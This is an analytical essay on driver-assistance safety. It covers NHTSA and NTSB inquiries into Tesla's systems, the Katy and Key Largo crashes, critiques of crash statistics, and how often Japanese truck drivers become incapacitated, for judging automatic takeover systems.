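In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It was concerned about crashes in updated cars, and later told Tesla it had identified 20. It also objected that part of the remedy was optional and easy for drivers to reverse. The 20 crashes are not enough to tell whether the update reduced the crash rate, which would also require knowing how far the cars had travelled and how often they had crashed before. The optional setting is a weakness regardless of the crash count, because the drivers who most need a safeguard may be the least likely to choose it.

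### Full Self-Driving and the sleeping drivers

NHTSA has opened two inquiries into Full Self-Driving, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). In October 2025, it opened an inquiry into 2.9 million cars after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* puts the total at 58 incidents, with more than a dozen crashes and nearly two dozen injuries.

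The other inquiry covers 3.2 million cars and concerns poor visibility. NHTSA escalated it to an engineering analysis in March 2026, one step short of ordering a recall. In some crashes, the system did not detect poor visibility until immediately before impact. Such failures are especially hard for a supervising driver to correct, because fog or glare that obscures the cameras' view can also hide the hazard from the driver, who has had no warning that the system is failing.

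Traffic violations are a different problem for the supervising driver, because the car itself creates the danger. The driver can see a red light but may expect the car to stop for it. By the time it is clear that the car will not stop, the driver may have only a second or two to brake.

On 10 September 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic member of Congress, asked Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy what the government was doing about misuse of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. His letter cited 43 videos, found by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. Seventeen were from 2026. Some may be staged, and people share videos because they are striking, so the number is weak evidence of how common this is. But even a few genuine cases would show that a Tesla can keep driving while its driver sleeps, despite the driver monitoring.

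Sleep is the clearest overlap between the two designs, because a driver who falls asleep while supervising the system is incapacitated. A supervised driving system may keep a sleeping driver alive for many miles by holding the car in its lane. But it removes the drifting that might wake the driver or alert other people, and a tired person who trusts the system may be more willing to set off. The videos cannot show whether the benefit outweighs these risks. Either way, the car should stop once the driver no longer responds.

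Tesla has said both systems require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel. This is the right instruction for a Level 2 system, but many owners say the systems let them take their hands off for long periods. The NTSB cites an IIHS survey of people with Level 2 systems from three manufacturers. Depending on the manufacturer, 12% to 52% were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving. Those who were more comfortable also reported doing more things unrelated to driving.

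Some drivers also deliberately defeat the monitoring. Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards when the cabin camera cannot see the driver properly. Tesla cannot reasonably prevent every attempt to cheat, but it can keep the system from continuing when it cannot verify that somebody is watching. This would also protect drivers who don't know their camera has failed.

### The accelerator in Katy, Texas

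On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight across a T-junction in Katy, Texas, and into a house at more than 70 mph, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The speed limit was 30 mph. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), states that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%.

The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, and also said they had passed out, according to The Next Web. Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that the driver "manually overrode self-driving", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The car's data support Elluswamy's account that the driver pressed the pedal, but do not show why. The Next Web also reports that investigators found searches on the driver's phone about the system being too timid, which might suggest that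 the driver pressed the pedal deliberately. The driver faces a manslaughter charge, and the victim's family is suing both the driver and Tesla.

The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause of the crash, so The Next Web is wrong to report that the agency found that the driver, not the software, caused it. Fortune (2026) more carefully writes that the accelerator finding suggests the software was not to blame.

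In the Katy crash, the driver overrode the car and someone else died. There are good reasons to let drivers override a machine, as the false steering in Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment showed, but an override that slows the car is usually much less dangerous than one that speeds it up. A car should nearly always respond to the brake pedal. It could be less responsive to full acceleration when it is already far over the speed limit, when the road ends ahead, or when the driver's eyes are closed.

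A limit on acceleration could hinder drivers who occasionally need to accelerate hard, for instance to get clear of a junction, so the car could reduce its power rather than ignore the pedal. One crash is not enough to decide where the limit should be, but a limit could have helped in the Katy crash whether the driver had fainted, confused the pedals or pressed the accelerator on purpose.

If the Katy driver did pass out, the crash would be a real example of an unconscious person accidentally overriding driver assistance. The same press of the pedal could cancel an emergency stop by Toyota's or Volvo Cars' takeover system.

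### Shared blame in court

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami considered another crash in which a driver overrode driver assistance by pressing the accelerator. In 2019, a driver using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, dropped a phone and reached for it while pressing the accelerator. The Model S went through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

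Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame, for speeding and overriding the system. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and had let people use it on roads it was not designed for. In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

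The verdict shows that a driver's override does not automatically free a manufacturer from liability. Dividing the blame seems reasonable, since a manufacturer can make a driver's carelessness more likely or more dangerous. But the 33% is a judgement about responsibility, and does not mean that Autopilot increased the risk of the crash by a third. Juries have reached different conclusions in other cases. In October 2023, a California jury cleared Tesla in a lawsuit over another fatal crash that the plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot.

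### Why case reports cannot give a crash rate

An investigation can reveal a mechanism that crash totals don't show. One well-documented case was enough to prove that a 0.2-second glance could reset Ford's timer, and a regulator does not need more cases before asking Ford to fix it. But the number of investigations depends on which crashes investigators hear about and choose to study, so it doesn't measure how often these resets lead to crashes.

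Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within the previous 30 seconds. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 and Ford 35. Tesla accounted for about 85% of reports but may have had a smaller share of the crashes, because most of its reports came from data that its cars transmitted automatically. Ford, by contrast, learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when the NTSB contacted the company.

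Suppose two manufacturers each have 1,000 crashes that meet the reporting criteria. If one learns of 90% of its crashes and the other of 5%, they will report 900 and 50, and the first will look 18 times as dangerous. Even with complete reports, calculating a crash rate would require the distance driven with each system on, and a fair comparison would also have to account for the type of road.

Case reports also leave out drivers who were inattentive and did not crash, so they are not enough to estimate how much inattention raises the risk of a crash. Suppose drivers were inattentive in 90% of crashes. If supervising drivers are inattentive 30% of the time, inattention makes a crash about 21 times as likely. If they are inattentive 80% of the time, the same 90% means that inattention makes a crash only a little more than twice as likely.

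Investigators also do not normally examine trips on which the driver looked up in time or the car steered safely while the driver slept. Leaving out these trips could make supervised driving look worse than it is, although unreported crashes could have the opposite effect.

Records of takeover systems are even less complete, because a successful stop may leave no crash to investigate and a harmful one may look like an ordinary rear-end collision. The European Union requires event recorders in new cars to store which safety and accident-avoidance systems were active in the 30 seconds before a crash. American rules do not require this record for driver assistance. If they did, investigators could establish whether a supervised driving system was on when a car hit an obstacle, and whether a stationary car had stopped itself.

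## Crash statistics for the two designs

Researchers can estimate how many crashes a system prevents by comparing the crash rates of cars that have it with those of similar cars that don't. These comparisons show a large benefit for automatic emergency braking and no clear effect for supervised driving systems. Tesla claims a very large benefit for its system, but much of the claimed benefit seems to come from the comparison Tesla chose. Takeover systems are much harder to evaluate this way because few crashes begin with an incapacitated driver.

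### Nissans and BMWs with Level 2 systems

Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, a study for IIHS, analysed police-reported crashes in 17 US states between 2013 and 2022. The cars were Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMW and Mini models from 2013 to 2017. Some had a Level 2 system, called ProPILOT Assist on the Nissans and Driving Assistant Plus on the BMWs. Cicchino compared these with cars that had only the matching background system, which was automatic emergency braking for rear-end crashes and lane departure prevention (another name for lane keeping assistance) for lane departures. She estimated mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and gender.

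A Level 2 system that works should reduce rear-end crashes and accidental lane departures on motorways. It should make little difference on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use it. The table shows the crash rate of cars with a Level 2 system divided by the rate of cars with only the background system, so 1 means no difference. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

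| Cars and crash type | Motorways | Roads with limits up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, lane departure | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, lane departure | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

The Nissans with ProPILOT Assist had about a quarter fewer of these crashes on motorways. But the reduction was even larger on slow roads, where the system would have been off most of the time, so something else about the cars or their owners probably explains at least part of the reduction. The difference in lane departures was greatest in the dark, which suggests that some of the cars had better headlights. People who paid extra for the system may also have driven differently.

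The mileage estimates also combine all types of road. Suppose that owners of Level 2 cars do 40% of their driving on motorways and other owners do 30%. If both groups were equally safe on every road, the Level 2 cars would still seem to crash 33% more often on motorways and 14% less often elsewhere. This would hide a real benefit on motorways and make the Level 2 cars look safer than they are on slow roads. The Nissan results therefore don't rule out a benefit from ProPILOT Assist.

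Cicchino also knew only which cars had a system, not when drivers used it. In one field test, drivers had Volvo's Pilot Assist on for between 8% and 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version. If the BMW drivers used theirs for 15%, and crash risk was otherwise the same on every mile, a system that halved the risk while it was on would lower the motorway crash rate by 7.5%, and one that doubled the risk would raise it by 15%. Both results are within the BMW confidence interval, so the study could not have distinguished between these two systems. Cicchino's conclusion that there is "no convincing evidence" of a benefit is accurate, but it is not evidence that there is no benefit.

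In 2021, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organisation, studied insurance claims for the same models. Claims for damage to other people's property were 8% lower for Nissans with emergency braking, and neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT Assist reduced them further. For BMWs, they were 13% lower with emergency braking and 25% lower with both emergency braking and adaptive cruise control. Driving Assistant Plus did not reduce them further. The extra benefit from cruise control is doubtful, because BMWs that had it also had a better version of emergency braking. An earlier HLDI bulletin had described early evidence that ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes.

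Systems that drivers use mainly on motorways also cannot reduce total crashes by much. According to Cicchino, only 6% of police-reported US crashes in 2021 were rear-end crashes or accidental lane departures on interstates. If drivers used a perfect system for half of their interstate miles, it could prevent about 3% of all crashes, and emergency braking would already have prevented some of those.

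### The statement attributed to the NTSB

In April 2026, news outlets reported that hands-free driving systems don't improve safety, according to NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy. That wording is a reporter's paraphrase from *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer* (Funk, 2026), an Associated Press story about the BlueCruise hearing. Homendy's quoted words were that the systems "function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements".

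*Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, Homendy's prepared speech for the hearing, contains that phrase almost word for word, as a summary of IIHS's 2024 research. The NTSB report cites the same research, Cicchino's study of Nissans and BMWs. So the statement about hands-free systems rests mainly on a study of systems that required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, in cars that were at least seven model years old by the time of the hearing.

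There is a little evidence on hands-free systems. Leslie and colleagues (2022), whom Cicchino cites, compared General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise on motorways and reported no meaningful difference in crash risk.

The NTSB also overstated Cicchino's findings. Its report says that Level 2 systems did not lower crash rates after controlling for factors such as headlight ratings. The Nissans did have lower crash rates, but Cicchino could not confidently attribute this to the system, partly because there was no information about each car's headlights. The NTSB's statement elsewhere that Level 2 systems "do not necessarily enhance safety" fits the evidence much better.

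IIHS president David Harkey compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024). The comparison is a fair description of what the crash data had shown by then, but partial automation also steers the car and can tempt the driver to look away.

### Tesla's claims for Full Self-Driving

In July 2025, Tesla's finance chief said a car using Full Self-Driving was 10 times safer. In November, Elon Musk showed shareholders a chart claiming 85% fewer crashes, or about seven times safer. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports that Tesla later counted 830 major collisions in roughly 4.4 billion miles with the system on in North America, or one per 5.3 million miles. Electrek reports that Tesla's figure for the average US driver is one per 660,000 miles, which makes the system look eight times safer.

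A Reuters investigation, which Carrier Management (2026) republished, found an error in the original tenfold claim. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but for other cars it counted crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Many of those are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, repeated the comparison using airbag crashes for both groups, and the ratio fell from 10 to about 3.

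The remaining threefold difference is still between new cars and old ones. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle 12.8, so many of the other vehicles lack automatic emergency braking. Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, used Tesla's own figures to make a closer comparison. According to Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Tesla's November 2025 report gave these distances per major collision, apparently for highways:

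| Car and driver | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Average US vehicle | 1.5 million |
| Tesla with active safety features, driven by hand | 5 million |
| Tesla with Full Self-Driving on | 8.9 million |

Full Self-Driving appears six times safer than the average vehicle but only 1.8 times safer than a Tesla driven manually with emergency braking active. Most of its apparent advantage over the average vehicle is therefore also present in Teslas driven without it.

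Road type affects any comparison that combines all miles. Tesla reports that 63% of its 2025 North American miles with Full Self-Driving on were on highways, compared with 46% of miles driven by hand in Teslas with active safety features. Tesla estimates that the average US driver has a major collision every 1.5 million miles on highways and every 505,000 miles elsewhere. At those rates, the difference in roads would make Full Self-Driving look 17% safer even if it had no effect. Koopman adds that "highway" is too broad a category, because some state highways have a fatality rate at least five times that of interstates.

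Drivers may differ too. Koopman suggests that people who pay for the system may be older and richer than average and live in areas with better roads. Suppose drivers under 25 crash three times as often as others and drive 10% of all miles but only 3% of miles with the system on. This difference alone would make the system look about 12% safer. Cicchino adjusted for age and gender, but Tesla did not in its comparison with the average US driver.

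Tesla counts a crash against Full Self-Driving only if the system was on at impact or during the five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over because the system made a mistake, then crashes seven seconds later, Tesla leaves the crash out of the system's total. If the crash is then counted as manual driving, both totals are skewed. Suppose each way of driving led to 100 crashes over the same distance, and this rule moved 10 from the system's total to the manual one. The system would have 90 crashes to manual driving's 110 and look 18% safer. NHTSA's longer window errs the other way, including some crashes that the system had nothing to do with.

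Tesla may also miss some of the worst crashes. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla says it received no data because the car was too badly damaged. This makes Teslas look safer than other vehicles, but it should matter less when comparing Teslas with the system on and off, because damage can stop a car from sending data in either case.

### Tesla's better comparison

For European regulators, Tesla compared Full Self-Driving with manually driven Teslas, separately for each type of road. Compared with manually driven Teslas that had active safety features, those using Full Self-Driving had major collisions 69% less often on main roads outside the highway network, 50% less often on busy urban roads and 40% less often on local streets. This comparison avoids the problems with crash definitions and much of the problem with road type, so it is the best evidence in Tesla's favour.

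Drivers still choose when to use the system, and they may steer by hand in heavy rain, roadworks or confusing traffic, where crashes are more likely. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that its results are not causal estimates. Tesla also limited the group using the system to cars with its newer Hardware 4 computer, but does not mention this limit for the hand-driven group.

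Tesla reports 99% fewer minor collisions during highway lane changes with the system on, a figure that is hard to believe. It may be so high because drivers swerve by hand in emergencies, so the lane changes most likely to end in a crash count as manual driving.

Some of the measured benefit may still be real. Tesla could test this by giving free trials to randomly chosen owners and comparing their crashes with those of owners who did not get a trial, whether the system was on or off. Random choice would make the two groups similar in age, roads and weather. Counting every crash would avoid the dispute over whether to attribute a crash to the system if it was on within five seconds of impact or within 30.

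### Crashes that the driver prevented

A person supervises Full Self-Driving, though Tesla describes its figures as a comparison with human drivers. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that they had seen clips of drivers resuming control at the last second after the system failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks. Tesla counts these trips as safe miles with the system on.

This is the right way to count for measuring how safe the car is with an attentive supervisor, but it is little help in judging how safe the machine would be alone. Under the two-failure model, if drivers corrected 19 in every 20 mistakes that would otherwise cause a major collision, a supervised rate of one collision per 5.3 million miles would imply an unsupervised rate of one per 265,000 miles. That is far worse than Tesla's figure for the average driver. On Tesla's numbers, the machine alone is worse than that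 average if drivers correct more than seven in eight of these mistakes.

A low crash rate under supervision is therefore not a good reason to relax supervision. Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla almost felt comfortable letting people text while the system drove, but would look closely at the safety statistics first. Those statistics cannot justify the change, because drivers who are texting would correct fewer of the system's mistakes. By May 2026 Tesla had not allowed texting.

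### The senators' request for proof

In June 2026, Democratic senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they asked whether the agency had independently evaluated the figures or requested the data behind them. They also asked about the five-second window, missing crash data and Tesla's practice of withholding details from public crash reports.

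The senators also wanted manufacturers to report how many vehicles they operate, how far the vehicles travel, and on what kinds of road. These data would probably be more useful than further debate about Tesla's marketing, because outside researchers could use them to calculate crash rates for every manufacturer.

A Tesla policy manager told Swedish officials that Full Self-Driving could save 32,000 lives, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*. That number is for the United States and assumes that Teslas using the system replace every vehicle, including lorries and motorcycles. It equals about 81% of the 39,345 US road deaths in 2024.

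### Why US incident reports cannot settle the question

The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's database of Level 2 crashes probably doesn't show their full extent, which limits its use as a check on Tesla's figures. Nine manufacturers reported fewer than 10 crashes each between July 2021 and December 2025. Yet an industry study of manufacturers with 80% of the US fleet, not including Tesla, found lane centring on 54% of their model-year 2023 cars. According to Funk, Homendy said it was unfair to conclude from Tesla's high count that its system was worse, because Tesla is much better at reporting crashes.

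The database also lacks the mileage data needed to calculate a crash rate. In 2017, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report that mileage. NHTSA describes the database as an early warning of possible defects, which is a reasonable use for it.

### Emergency braking and lane departure prevention

The evidence for background systems is much stronger. US studies of several manufacturers, cited by Cicchino, found that automatic emergency braking with a forward collision warning reduces rear-end crashes by 49% to 50%. Cicchino also found a 49% reduction for Nissans on motorways, with a confidence interval from 29% to 64%. Harkey also cited a 30% reduction in crashes with pedestrians, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024).

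Lane departure prevention has a smaller effect, reducing the relevant crashes by 7% to 12%. Cicchino's estimates for BMWs and Nissans were 9% and 11%, though neither was statistically significant. The effect may be smaller partly because only about half of drivers keep the function on. On the Nissan Rogue, drivers had to switch it on again for every trip, so even fewer probably used it.

These percentages apply only to particular kinds of crash. Emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car hits the one ahead. If these make up 20% of a driver's crashes, the braking reduces total crashes by 10%, much less than the 50% and 80% in the earlier illustration of manual driving with a machine backup. It also works less well at high speed and for trucks and motorcycles.

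More recent data suggest that the benefits of several background systems add up. HLDI (2025) studied Mazdas with six increasingly complete feature sets, from emergency braking alone to a package that added adaptive cruise control, lane departure prevention, pedestrian detection, a driver attention alert and automatic braking in reverse. CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026) reports reductions in insurance claims of up to 39%.

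However, much of this benefit came from avoiding minor damage. Braking in reverse helped a lot because low-speed parking incidents make up the bulk of insurance claims, according to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features*. The 39% figure therefore doesn't measure a reduction in the risk of death or serious injury.

### Why the results do not carry over to takeover systems

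None of these studies tested a takeover system, which has to keep control until the car has stopped because the driver may never respond. Emergency braking acts for only a second or two, after which the driver continues. Lane departure prevention makes a brief steering correction. This is often enough for a distracted driver, who looks up and resumes steering, but if the driver is unconscious, the car may then drift towards the other side of the lane.

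Takeover systems also address far fewer crashes. The Japanese transport ministry's figure of 200 to 300 crashes a year from sudden illness is about 0.1% of the roughly 300,000 injury crashes that Japanese police record annually. NHTSA attributed 1.3% of the crashes in its 2005 to 2007 national survey of crash causes to drivers' medical emergencies, but the survey covered only crashes to which an ambulance had been sent, so it probably included too many ill drivers. Police, however, may fail to recognise a faint when the driver has died or doesn't remember it. The 1% in the earlier takeover model is therefore plausible but may be too high. Drivers who fall asleep would add to the share.

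Emergency braking already prevents some of these crashes, so adding a takeover system to a car that has it can prevent only the rest.

If illness causes 1% of crashes and a takeover system prevents 80% of those, total crashes fall by 0.8%. A reduction this small would be very hard to detect in an ordinary crash study. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 240,000 crashes in each group of cars. Cicchino's analysis of lane departures on motorways included only 69 crashes among Nissans with ProPILOT Assist.

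Researchers could compare the designs much better by counting only crashes that began with an incapacitated driver. If cars without the system had 20 such crashes and cars with it had four over the same distance, the difference would be clear. If these make up 1% of all crashes, researchers would have to examine about 2,000 crashes to find those 20. The hard part would be establishing what had happened to each driver, which requires medical records as well as data from the car.

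A fair study would also need to measure the harm from false interventions. In the rear-end analysis, Cicchino counted cars that hit the vehicle ahead, which is right for emergency braking. A car that a takeover system stops for no reason is more likely to be hit from behind, so researchers would need to count those crashes too.

### The record in aircraft

Systems that take over from the operator have a longer record in aircraft than in cars. The US Air Force began fitting an automatic ground-collision avoidance system to F-16 fighters in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain, and if a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, including a trainee who lost consciousness in a hard turn in 2016. It responds to the terrain rather than the pilot's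 condition, so it resembles emergency braking more than a strict takeover system. Garmin's Autoland, which US regulators first approved in 2020, is closer to a strict takeover system. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding, and it then chooses an airport, lands and stops. It was first used in a real emergency in Colorado in December 2025, after a plane lost cabin pressure, although the operator said both pilots were conscious and had let the system continue. A few cases can be convincing in aviation because an unconscious pilot diving towards the ground would almost certainly have died. They are weaker evidence about the risk of false interventions on a road, because aircraft rarely follow each other as closely as cars do.

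## Heavy trucks and the case for automatic takeover

A driver who faints in a heavy truck endangers other people far more than one who faints in a car. Suppose a 25-tonne truck travelling at 80 km/h hits a stationary 1.5-tonne car at the back of a queue and pushes it along. The car reaches about 75 km/h almost instantly, while the truck slows by less than 5 km/h. If another 1.5-tonne car had hit it at the same speed, each car would have changed speed by 40 km/h. The truck also keeps most of its energy, so it can hit the next vehicle in the queue.

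This is a good reason to want takeover systems in trucks first. But the systems would also sometimes intervene when the driver is not incapacitated, and a truck stopped in a live lane is a serious hazard. Whether the benefit outweighs this risk depends largely on how often truck drivers become incapacitated, and Japan's transport ministry publishes figures that allow a rough estimate.

### Less room in the lane and on the shoulder

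A truck 2.5 metres wide has only 0.55 metres to spare on each side of a 3.6-metre lane, compared with 0.9 metres for the car in the earlier example. If the truck is half a degree off course at 80 km/h when the driver loses consciousness, it reaches the lane line in 2.8 seconds. That is about a second sooner than the car did at 100 km/h, so automatic steering is even more urgent for a truck.

Trucks also need more distance to stop in an emergency. If a car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and a loaded truck at 5, the car needs 31 metres to stop from 80 km/h and the truck needs 49. This difference matters a great deal for automatic emergency braking but much less for a takeover system, which brakes gently. At 2.5 metres per second squared, both vehicles need 99 metres.

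Gentle braking also makes a truck with a trailer less likely to jackknife. Under hard braking, the trailer can push the tractor unit round until the two fold together at the coupling. This is most likely on a wet road or in a bend, and an unconscious driver cannot correct it. According to MLIT, the UN steering rule for takeover functions limits deceleration to 4 metres per second squared, but a sensible designer would stay well below that for an articulated truck on a wet road.

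Moving to the shoulder helps less if the truck does not fit. The 10-foot shoulder at the site of the San Antonio crash would have held a truck with about half a metre to spare, but on a shoulder 1.75 metres wide, 0.75 metres of the truck would stick out into the lane. Length is also a problem at level crossings, which MLIT lists among the places where a takeover system should avoid stopping. A long truck's cab can be clear of the tracks while its trailer is still on them.

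Truck drivers work long hours, and many are approaching retirement. Since April 2024, Japanese rules have normally limited them to 3,300 hours on duty a year, including waiting and breaks, but a single working day can still last 15 hours. MLIT reports that the number of drivers is falling while their average age rises. Among truck drivers who fell ill at work in 2024, the largest age group was 60 to 64.

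### Japan's 398 reports of illness in 2024

Japanese transport companies must report to the ministry when illness prevents a driver from continuing. Reports rose from 220 in 2014 to 418 in 2023, then fell to 398 in 2024.

| Vehicle | Drivers | Reports in 2024 | Death or injury | Damage only | No collision | Reports per 100,000 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route bus | 70,000 | 165 | 7 | 12 | 146 | 236 |
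| Charter and contract bus | 40,000 | 30 | 2 | 6 | 22 | 75 |
| Taxi | 250,000 | 67 | 10 | 31 | 26 | 27 |
| Truck | 850,000 | 136 | 9 | 54 | 73 | 16 |

Among route-bus drivers, 88% of cases ended without a collision, compared with 54% among truck drivers. One possible reason is that bus drivers stop sooner, perhaps because they have passengers to protect and a control room to call. Another is that bus companies report mild illnesses that truck companies never hear about. A truck driver with stomach pain can rest in a lay-by and arrive an hour late, while a bus driver who abandons a route leaves passengers at the roadside and a cancelled service that someone has to explain.

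Drivers fall ill from a wide range of causes, not all of which incapacitate them. Of 3,240 drivers who fell ill between 2015 and 2024, 15% had heart disease, 13% had a stroke or another brain disease, and 3% had aortic disease. Another 12% had respiratory or digestive illnesses, and most of the rest were classed as "other" or "unknown". A takeover system that looks for a slumped body or closed eyes may be of little use to a driver with severe stomach cramps, who can usually still pull over.

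The most sudden illnesses were often fatal. About 61% of the drivers with heart disease died, as did 72% of those with aortic disease. A controlled stop would have protected other people, but many of these drivers might still have died unless help arrived quickly.

In 2024, 175 drivers noticed they were unwell but started or continued driving anyway, and 131 of them crashed. The year's reports list 131 crashes in total, which would mean that every driver who crashed had felt ill beforehand. That is hard to believe for sudden heart failure, so the companies may have defined feeling unwell broadly. Even if only half of the drivers who crashed had felt ill, persuading drivers to stop at the first symptoms could prevent many of these crashes without new equipment.

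### One report per 12.5 million hours

Assuming each of the 850,000 truck drivers spends 2,000 hours a year at the wheel, they drive a total of 1.7 billion hours a year. The 136 reports amount to one for every 12.5 million hours of driving.

Suppose every truck has a takeover system that recognises all real cases of incapacitation and stops a healthy driver once per million hours. The system would make about 12 false stops for each real case, or 1,700 a year across the country, even though an individual driver would experience only one in 500 years of work.

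The ratio is worse if only the drivers who crashed are counted. There was no collision in 73 of the 136 cases, so automatic takeover could have prevented at most 63 crashes, with 27 false stops for each one.

A false stop is usually less serious than a crash, so the system could still be worthwhile. If, as in the earlier takeover model, it prevented 80% of the relevant crashes and one false stop in 100 caused a crash, it would prevent about 50 truck crashes a year and cause 17. But only nine of the 63 relevant crashes killed or injured anyone, so it would prevent about seven injury crashes. People in a car that runs into the back of a stationary truck on a motorway are very likely to be injured. If all 17 new crashes caused injuries, the system would cause more injury crashes than it prevented. To avoid that, it could make no more than one false stop per 2.4 million hours.

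The car example also assumed one false stop per 10 million km. At an average of 60 km/h, Japan's truck drivers cover about 100 billion km a year. That rate would therefore produce about 10,000 false stops and 100 crashes a year, twice as many crashes as the system prevented. If the official reports were complete, a rate that seemed acceptable for cars would be too high for trucks.

The reports of truck drivers falling ill are very unlikely to be complete. If truck drivers fell ill as often as the reports suggest route-bus drivers do, there would be about 2,000 truck cases a year instead of the 136 reported. At that rate, the same system would make slightly fewer false stops than there were real cases. However, most of the missing cases are probably mild illnesses in drivers who stopped by themselves and did not need a takeover system.

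Illness crashes missing from the count matter more for the argument. An employer or police officer may blame carelessness for a crash that began with a faint, especially if the driver died. Route bus drivers have nearly four times as many reported illness crashes per driver as truck drivers. Part of the gap may come from buses driving in towns, where there is more to hit. But if the true rate for trucks matched the bus rate, trucks would have about 230 of these crashes a year, and false stops per crash would fall from 27 to about 7.

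### Sleep that the illness reports leave out

The ministry's illness figures include falling asleep only if there are signs of sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops at night and the person is sleepy by day. Between 7% and 10% of Japanese male truck drivers have moderate or severe breathing problems during sleep, and people with apnoea crash at 2.4 times the rate of others, according to research cited by MLIT. Yet companies attributed only 13 of the 3,240 illnesses in ten years to apnoea. The ministry did not explicitly tell companies to report suspected cases until March 2022, so the figures for earlier years probably missed most of them.

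A committee that investigates serious commercial-vehicle crashes for the ministry has published 66 reports. It attributed 16 of the crashes to drivers falling asleep from overwork and 11 to illness, according to MLIT. The committee chooses crashes for their importance, so the sample is not representative. But if the same proportions held for all trucks, counting sleep as well as illness would more than double the number of crashes that a takeover system might prevent.

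An alarm can wake a sleeping driver, so a system might prevent many of these crashes without completing an emergency stop. These cases would be hard to count, because a driver who wakes up and keeps driving is unlikely to report the incident.

The accuracy required is still very high. A camera that assesses the driver once a second makes 3,600 assessments an hour, so one false stop per million hours would allow only one error in 3.6 billion assessments. No designer could expect that from single images. A warning before the stop makes the target realistic, as in the earlier takeover model. If the camera wrongly suspects incapacity once per 1,000 hours, and healthy drivers fail to respond to one warning in 1,000, there will be one false stop per million hours. Each driver would get about two unnecessary warnings a year, which seems tolerable.

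### The Okazaki and Atsugi crashes

On the morning of 15 February 2018, a heavy truck carrying about three tonnes of car parts ran into a line of vehicles at a red light in Okazaki, central Japan. The crash involved six vehicles, killed the driver of a small car and seriously injured another truck driver. The driver who caused it had been ill with a fever, stomach pain and diarrhoea since the day before, but had not told the company and planned to see a doctor that afternoon. By the time the truck reached the line, the driver was half conscious and too weak to brake or steer.

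The truck was about 7 km from the company's usual filling station, where the driver had planned to rest. The driver had left before 4 a.m. without the compulsory pre-shift fitness check, and the company had not carried out the medical examination required for new employees.

A camera that monitored posture might have detected the driver's condition in time, as might a steering sensor if it reacted quickly enough. Automatic emergency braking seems better suited to the last few seconds, because it reacts to the queue rather than the driver. An emergency button would have helped only if the driver had been willing to press it, and a driver willing to do that could also have pulled over.

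The second crash was deadlier but is a weaker argument for takeover. At 3:26 a.m. on 10 November 2022, a heavy truck ran into the back of a traffic jam on the Tomei Expressway in Atsugi, near Tokyo. The vehicles caught fire and four people died, including the truck's driver. MLIT reports that investigators concluded the driver had probably not fallen asleep but had been in a state of low alertness, in which a driver can be as inattentive as a drowsy one without feeling sleepy. They blamed the monotony of the road and the body's natural low point between 2 and 4 a.m.

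If that is right, a takeover system would probably have detected a driver sitting upright with open eyes and done nothing. The conclusion is partly guesswork, since nobody could ask the driver. But the case illustrates how a truck can kill several people when its driver is inattentive but far from incapacitated. Emergency braking addresses far more of those crashes than a takeover system does.

### Takeover systems already on sale

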